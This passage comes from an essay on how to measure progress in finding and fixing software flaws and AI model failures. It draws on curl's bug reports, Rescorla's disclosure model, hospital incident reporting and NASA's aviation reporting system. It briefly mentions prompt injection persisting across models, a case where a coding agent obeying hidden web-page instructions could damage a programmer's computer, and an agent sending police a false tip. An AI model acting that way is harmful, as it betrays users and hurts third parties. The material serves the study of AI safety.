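A fall to 170 by October would support Mozilla's view only if its effort had stayed the same. The number of fixes would also fall if its engineers moved on to other work after the first rush, or if Claude had found all the flaws it could recognise but missed others that a better model could find. To tell these explanations apart, Mozilla could keep a copy of Firefox 150 and run the same model on it every month with the same budget, then run a newer model on the same copy. If the old model found little but the new one found hundreds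 more, the old model had reached its limit well before the flaws ran out.

By the autumn of 2026, software in general showed no sign of running out of old flaws. Lbath and colleagues found that reports of very old severe bugs were still much more frequent than in 2025. Many of the programs with these bugs had probably received less attention than Firefox, so the number of flaws left in Firefox could be falling while the total number of reports rises.

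Better tools also change the calculation in Rescorla's argument. If attackers can run a similar model on the same code, they are more likely to find what Mozilla found, and p rises. Automatic updates leave fewer people on the old version, which makes public exploitation less costly. If they cut Cpub from $1 million to $250,000 while Cpriv stays at $250,000, the value that p must exceed falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Finding and fixing flaws in a browser that updates itself is therefore easier to justify than it was for the operating systems of 2004.

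Even when the number of flaws is falling, users may get little extra protection until most of them are gone. Rescorla cites theoretical work by Anderson showing that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker, because the attacker needs to find only one and the defender needs to find them all. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding any particular flaw. With 1,000 flaws left, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 500 left the chance is 92 per cent, and with 100 left it is still 39 per cent.

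### Whether an AI model can run out of failures

Discovery models assume that a program stays the same, has a definite number of separate flaws, and loses each one when somebody fixes it. None of these assumptions fits an AI model well. A developer can't find every wording of an attack, because people can always write another, but it could still reduce the number of failure modes or make each of them rarer. A count of successful prompts doesn't show which kind of progress the developer has made.

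The audit by Iyer and colleagues gave no sign that researchers are running out of new types of attack, but it covered the whole field, so it can't show whether any one model has fewer failures left.

Developers also replace models before testers have had much time with them. If the failures in an AI model had a half-life of 2.6 years, similar to the lower limit for OpenBSD, and its developer replaced it after six months, testers would have found only about an eighth of them. OpenBSD's testers could continue where they had left off because most of the old code remained. Whether testers of AI models can do so depends on how many of the same failures the next model has.

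Suppose a model has 100 failures and the developer finds and fixes 30. Of the other 70, 80 per cent, or 56, carry over to the next model, and the rest disappear as a side effect of retraining. If the next model also has 44 new failures, the total is 100 again. If it has only 20 new ones, the total falls to 76, or to 91 if half of the 30 repairs don't survive the retraining. The number of failures therefore falls over several generations only if repairs last and new models don't add too many failures.

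Some failures carry over to new models. The best example is prompt injection, which stayed at the top of OWASP's list in 2026 even though developers had released new models since the previous edition. The evasion attacks that Bieringer and colleagues describe suggest that switching to another supplier's model may not remove a weakness either.

A failure can also persist in a weaker form, like the biased reasoning that Anthropic saw decline over successive models. This is progress, but strictly speaking it doesn't reduce the number of failure modes left.

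There is some evidence that repairs can carry over too. The training methods from the experiment by Chen and colleagues also worked on larger models, so a developer could reuse a method on its next model even if the effect of the original training did not survive. But the researchers did not follow one commercial model through several generations, so the experiment doesn't measure how often repairs last in practice.

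Giving a model new tools can increase the number of vulnerabilities even when the model stays the same. A chatbot that obeys hidden instructions in a web page may only give a silly answer. If the developer lets it write files, as in the Cursor case, an attacker can use the same failure mode to damage a programmer's computer. A developer could therefore reduce the number of failure modes in its model while its product becomes more dangerous.

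Rescorla's exception for private fixes is particularly relevant to AI services. He thought private fixes were generally impossible for open-source programs, and that attackers might learn about flaws in closed-source programs by studying the patches. When a company runs a model on its own computers, users never receive a patch to study. The company can retrain the model and replace it for everyone at once, so finding a failure need not help attackers. However, outsiders may never hear about the failure, and other developers' models may have the same one.

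A study like the OpenBSD one would be possible for AI models if developers kept their old versions. Researchers could run the same test on each earlier model to see when a failure first appeared, although they couldn't trace it to a line of code. They would need to repeat each test, since a failure that occurs in 2 per cent of trials is easy to miss. Outsiders could do this for models they can download, but for most commercial services they would need the developer's help.

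Suppose testers spend 500 hours on one model and find 40 failures, which the developer fixes. They then spend 500 hours on its successor, using the same methods, and find 30. Of these, 18 also occur in the old model, so the testers missed them the first time. The successor introduced the other 12. The fall from 40 to 18 would be evidence that fewer of the old failures remain, and comparing 40 with the total of 30 would understate it. The testers' greater familiarity with the system should have helped them find more failures the second time, so the true fall might be larger.

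## When discovery deserves credit as progress

If testers find 40 failures and the developer fixes them, few people would deny the developer credit for the repairs. It is less clear that finding the failures deserves credit of its own. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. The failure existed before anyone found it.
2. Knowing about the failure lowers the harm that people can expect from it.
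3. A new catalogue entry means that people know about one more failure.

If all three premises are true of a new entry, it is progress even before anyone has fixed the failure. But each premise is true of only some entries, so anyone who gives every entry the same credit will misjudge many.

### Whether the failure was already there

Old software flaws show that failures exist before people find them. In June 2026 the maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one update. One was 25 years old, according to *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026). Finding it did not make the program worse. The curl team works out when each confirmed flaw entered the code, so it can check how long each published vulnerability went unnoticed.

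But software also acquires new flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and still a lead developer, admits in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the project keeps adding flaws as it fixes bugs and builds features. AI developers may change much more of their product in one update.

Developers can tell old failures from new ones by running a new test on older models. For example, if the current model fails in 12 of 200 trials, the developer can run the same 200 trials on last year's model to see whether it already had the problem.

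| Result for last year's model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It fails in 11 trials | The failure is pre-existing and about as common as before |
| It fails in 3 trials | The failure is pre-existing, but something in the update made it more common |
| It never fails | The failure is probably new, though the old model could still have a failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent |
| It can't do the task at all | The test can't settle the question |

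The last result will be common with AI agents. A model that can't operate a web browser can't send the police a false tip through an online form. If its successor sends one, the failure is new to users, even if the older model had the same poor judgement and lacked only the skill to act on it.

A rerun can also make failures look newer than they are. If testers spent 80 hours refining an attack against the current model, the final wording may fail on the old one even if the old one was just as vulnerable. For a fair comparison, the testers need similar time to adapt the attack to the old model. They should also test the old model with this year's tools. If it then fails too, the weakness is old and the new tools made it dangerous.

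After several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic compared biased reasoning across its models in this way. Such reasoning had become less common from one production model to the next, so the newest model had not introduced it.

Crediting developers for finding pre-existing failures can reward carelessness. A developer that released a model carelessly last year has more of these failures to find this year than a careful developer does, so it can earn more credit. Even a clear result from rerunning the tests on last year's model shows only that this year's update didn't cause the failures.

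### What knowing about a failure is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by choosing with it than without it. If they would make the same choice either way, the information has no value in this sense.

Take a company whose email assistant has a flaw. There is a 10 per cent chance that attackers will use it within a year and cause $2 million of damage, so the expected loss is $200,000. If the company learns about the flaw, it can spend $50,000 on restricting what the assistant may do, which cuts the chance to 2 per cent:

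cost if the company acts = $50,000 + 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $90,000

Knowing about the flaw is worth $110,000 to the company. The knowledge would be worth nothing if the only remedy cost $250,000, because the company would do better to leave the assistant as it is, or if the remedy cost $50,000 but nobody read the report. The catalogue would gain one entry in all three cases.

One vulnerability report about curl shows what a valuable discovery looks like. The curl team released version 8.23.0 on 14 October 2026, a few weeks earlier than planned, because somebody had reported a "rather significant flaw" (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities, none of which had led the team to change the date. A count of entries would give all 22 the same weight.

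Finding a failure may deserve credit even if nobody can fix it. Companies that know about prompt injection, for example, can at least contain it. Knowledge of a failure can also become useful later, as when Chen and colleagues' automated researchers used benchmarks that others had built for known failures. A discovery could reasonably get provisional credit if it comes with a test others can use, and more credit once somebody acts on it.

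Publishing a vulnerability can do harm because attackers also learn about it, although in the standard theory information can't hurt a person who is free to ignore it. Suppose the company with the email assistant takes three months to restrict it, and publicity during that time adds 8 percentage points to the chance of an attack. This raises the expected loss by $160,000, to $250,000. The company would have done better if nobody had found the flaw, for much the same reason that Rescorla gave for not disclosing some flaws.

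Publicity does less damage if attackers can easily find the flaw themselves. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that people using AI tools may find the same flaw several days running. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, thinks it is pointless to keep such flaws secret while developers prepare a fix, because somebody else can publish them the next day. Stenberg wrote in his weekly report of 24 October 2026 that the curl team would handle reports of low and medium severity in public from 26 October and keep more serious ones private. This division seems sensible, because keeping minor flaws secret gains little when anyone can find them, and outsiders can help to fix them.

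Reports also take up their readers' time. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes spending almost all his working days on security reports, which were arriving at more than one a day in the spring of 2026. By late October, about ten a day were arriving for a stretch. If a team can properly investigate five reports a day, the sixth may delay more important work. Its value is then the harm it prevents minus the harm the delay causes, so even an accurate report can have negative value.

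### How curl's reports multiplied

Once people earn money or reputation from entries, they can add more entries without learning anything more. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. A finder can split one flaw into five reports, report trivial faults, or exaggerate a fault's severity. The curl project has experienced most of these problems, and Stenberg has published unusually detailed figures.

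From April 2019 the project offered a cash reward, or bounty, for each confirmed vulnerability reported through HackerOne. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each, according to Stenberg's post on ending the programme. In the early years more than 15 per cent of submissions were real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5 per cent were, as people sent in flaws that AI systems had invented.

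At a 5 per cent success rate and the average payment, a submission was worth about $57 to the person who sent it:

0.05 × $1,150 ≈ $57

That is a good return for someone who can produce a report in a few minutes with a language model, while the curl team might need a long time to show that the flaw doesn't exist. Stenberg also complained, according to the open-source news site LWN, that people submitting reports had reason to call every flaw critical. He asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting to it. The team ended the bounty in January 2026. It concluded, in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

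The number of reports then rose further, but most of them were now good. Stenberg gives the rates relative to earlier years, so the table sets 2024 at 100 reports. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15 to 16% | 15 to 16 |
| 2025 | 200 to 250 | Below 5% | Fewer than 13 |
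| Spring 2026 | 400 to 500 | 15 to 16% | 60 to 80 |

Reports at least doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of confirmed vulnerabilities probably fell. Reports then doubled again, and confirmed vulnerabilities rose at least fourfold. A count of reports alone would show two similar increases, although only the second came mostly from reports of real vulnerabilities.

Curl's experience doesn't show how much difference ending the bounty made. AI tools improved at about the same time, and Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that this was the main reason for the better reports, since many other projects had seen the same change. Although a bounty can reward false reports, a comparison that HackerOne made for curl suggests that money wasn't the whole cause of the flood. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties but had seen no meaningful increase in reports over the previous year.

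Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that false reports had practically disappeared by October 2026, even though all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI in some way. AI systems, like human reporters, were still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability.

One email in November shows how much this can affect a count. The curl team had asked Anthropic to include the program in its OSS Scanner service, which uses AI to look for security flaws in open-source code. Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The curl team's verdicts on the 45 were as follows, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

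| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

A cataloguer could count this email as 68 entries, 45 entries, 41 real problems or 5 vulnerabilities. The finding that was completely wrong came with a recommended change that would have introduced into curl the vulnerability it described.

Curl's developers could still fix the 41 real problems, and many reports included a working demonstration of the fault. But Stenberg notes that AI systems tend to find bugs that no user has run into. Fixing these may therefore prevent less harm than fixing bugs that users had noticed, and a count of fixes wouldn't show the difference.

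A large number of discoveries can also contain few new ideas. @IT (2026), a Japanese technology site, reports that curl's developers merged 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months with help from AI tools. Stenberg said in May that these tools had found many new examples of known types of flaw, but no new types. The fixes improved curl but added less to programmers' knowledge of how software fails.

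Recipients can also change the count. The curl team has raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities and now classes many unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. Stenberg thinks readers should keep this in mind when they consider the 11 per cent confirmation rate for Anthropic's email, which was below the year's average. The new standard may be better, and the team lets outsiders see and dispute its assessments. But if curl publishes fewer CVE records next year, part of the drop may be due to the stricter standard.

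### Three developers with forty flaws each

Suppose three developers each have a system with 40 undiscovered flaws. Developer A searches hard, finds 30 and fixes 24. Developer B finds five and fixes them all. Developer C also finds and fixes five, but logs each flaw as six entries, for a total of 30.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Known flaws still open | 6 | 0 | 0 |
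| Resolution rate | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Flaws actually left | 16 | 35 | 35 |

Ranking the developers by open flaws or resolution rate would put A last, although its system has fewer than half as many flaws left as the others. Ranking them by entries would put A level with C and ahead of B, but C's system is exactly as safe as B's. Mean repair time wouldn't help either, because it would leave out A's six open flaws, which are probably the hardest to fix.

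Counting distinct flaws fixed would put A first with 24, and B and C level with five, as long as somebody merged C's entries. That count would be a fair measure of their repair work, but it ranks their safety correctly only because all three began with 40 flaws. A fourth developer that began with 10 flaws and found and fixed five would also score five, although it would have only five left.

None of the developers can fill in the bottom row of the table, but an outside auditor could estimate it by testing all three systems with the same methods for the same number of hours. If the auditor had an even chance of finding each remaining flaw, it would find about eight in A's system and 17 or 18 in each of the others. The auditor would also see that C's 30 entries describe five flaws.

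The audit has to be thorough enough to find a good share of the flaws. With an even chance of finding each flaw, and independent finds, the auditor would find at least as many flaws in A's system as in B's less than 1 per cent of the time. With only a 10 per cent chance, this would happen about a quarter of the time, and the auditor would expect to find 1.6 flaws in A's system and 3.5 in B's. The developers also shouldn't know the tests in advance, or they could fix just the flaws that the auditor looks for.

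### When more reported errors are a good sign

Hospitals have a similar problem with reports of mistakes. In 1996 Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, published research on medication errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals. Units whose members rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. Edmondson had expected well-led units to have fewer errors. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, so ranking units by error rate would have made some of the best-led ones look the most dangerous.

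Edmondson's explanation was that staff in these units were more willing to report mistakes. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed each unit and ranked it by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

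The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because staff had volunteered them, and 0.31 for errors that also turned up in a review of patients' charts. Edmondson's explanation predicts this pattern, because charts depend less on whether staff feel safe to speak. With only eight units, however, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Her study doesn't show that the open units made fewer errors. She acknowledged that she couldn't separate the number of errors people made from the number they reported, and that any claim about actual errors was speculation.

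*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined nearly 5.9 million reports from acute hospitals in England over about ten years. The number of reports rose to more than a million a year, which the researchers attributed to governments' emphasis on safety and to staff's willingness to report. They then used 2011 figures to check whether hospitals with more reports had better results.

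Howell and colleagues found almost no correlation between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate (−0.01), and no significant correlation with patients' satisfaction. Reporting was somewhat higher where staff said their hospital encouraged it (0.26) and somewhat lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak but in the same direction as Edmondson's. Howell and colleagues also write that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but the correlation they give, −0.15 per bed, is not statistically significant. They advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

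A high number of reports may mean that people feel free to report problems, but it is poor evidence that the workplace is safe. An AI developer with a very short list of failures may have a good system, or testers who expect trouble if they report a problem. A confidential survey of the testers would help outsiders tell which.

Aviation has gone further in rewarding people for reporting. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report incidents confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. A person who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or people who have committed a violation in the previous five years. By the end of 2023, the system had received 2,068,784 reports, according to NASA's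 *ASRS Program Briefing*.

The waiver makes people more willing to report, but it also affects who reports and why. The number of reports also depends on the number of flights. Reports fell 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. This doesn't mean that aviation became that much safer, or that people in it knew that much less about safety.

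Two of NASA's practices would suit AI catalogues. Analysts combine several reports of one event into a single record, which removes much of the reward for splitting one failure into several entries. They also alert whoever can correct a hazard. By the end of 2023 they had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports, and NASA publishes some of the replies. After one alert, a representative of Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted marking and move it so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for a taxiway. A catalogue that recorded such responses would have evidence that its entries changed what people did.

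NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes the reports as complementary to data from mandatory, statistical and monitoring systems. According to doc.surf's *aviation safety reporting system*, NASA also cautions against using the reports statistically, because people choose whether to submit them. If reports of a hazard rise, investigators can check flight data and accident records to see whether the hazard itself has become more common. AI developers have much less data to check their catalogues against.

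### Credit only after a fix

In reliability-growth testing, engineers run a prototype of a new machine until it fails, find the cause, change the design and run it again. They give the prototype no credit for a fault they have found but not fixed, because the prototype will keep failing in the same way.

A model that the statistician Larry Crow developed for the US Army works out how much credit a set of fixes should get:

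failure rate after the fixes = A + (1 − d) × B + d × h

A is the rate of failures from causes the engineers leave alone, and B is the rate from causes they fix. The average fix removes a share d of the failures from its cause. Finally, h is the rate at which new fixable causes are still turning up when the test ends.

Suppose a prototype fails 20 times in 1,000 hours. Four of the failures have a cause that is too expensive to remove. The engineers fix the causes of the other 16, and each fix removes 70 per cent of the failures from its cause. At the end of the test, new causes are turning up at a rate of three per 1,000 hours:

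0.004 + 0.3 × 0.016 + 0.7 × 0.003 = 0.0109 failures an hour

The average time between failures rises from 50 hours to about 92. If the engineers had found the same causes but fixed none of them, d would be zero and the time would stay at 50 hours. A steady supply of new causes makes the result worse because it suggests that many others remain unfixed. If Developer C split its entries and counted each variant as a new cause, h would rise and its system would look less reliable.

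This rule protects well against empty discoveries, but it suits machines better than AI models. It requires test conditions that resemble normal use, whereas an attacker looks for unusual conditions in which the system fails. The share d often depends on the engineers' own judgement. A design change to one part of a machine usually does not affect most other parts, while retraining a model to remove one failure can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

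The rule also gives no credit to people who warn others about a fault they can't fix themselves. This would be unfair to an outside researcher whose report lets ten other companies protect their own products, though it may be fair to the maker of the prototype. It therefore makes sense to credit developers for verified fixes and researchers, separately, for distinct findings that others have confirmed and used.

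### Comparing discovery with gains in capability

We can't tell whether safety is keeping up with capability by comparing the growth of a catalogue with the improvement in AI models. Suppose a catalogue grows from 100 entries to 150 in a year, while the best model's score on a mathematics benchmark rises from 40 to 60 per cent. Both have grown by half. But if the catalogue's editors had also split every entry in two, it would have grown by 200 per cent, and if the benchmark's designers had chosen harder problems, the model's score might have risen by much less.

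The other measures don't solve this. A developer might cut its time to mitigation from 40 days to 20, or raise its coverage of a growing catalogue from 80 to 90 per cent. Nobody has a rule for converting either improvement into points on a mathematics test.

Counting entries can also mislead because many of them result from gains in AI capability. The curl team received so many good reports in 2026 largely because AI systems had become better at finding flaws in code. Counting those reports as safety progress would mistake a gain in capability for a gain in safety. Attackers can use the same systems, so the reports are also a sign that users face more capable attackers.

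A comparison is possible if both kinds of progress affect the same outcome. Suppose a developer keeps last year's version of its product, and testers keep last year's attack tools. They try each set of tools on each version, with the same number of hours, and measure how often the attacks succeed:

| | Last year's product | This year's product |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attack tools | 20% | 10% |
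| This year's attack tools | 40% | 25% |

The developer's work reduced the success rate of attacks using this year's tools from 40 to 25 per cent. But the rate users face rose from 20 to 25 per cent, because attackers' tools improved more than the product did. Both improvements are measured in percentage points of successful attacks, so one can be subtracted from the other.

The size of each change still depends on what the testers hold constant. Better tools added 20 points against the old product but 15 against the new one. Better defences removed 10 points against the old tools but 15 against the new ones. The net rise is 5 points either way.

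The comparison applies only to the attacks in the test, and a success rate doesn't measure harm. If the developer has twice as many customers this year and now lets its product make payments, attacks that succeed 25 per cent of the time could do far more damage than they would have last year.
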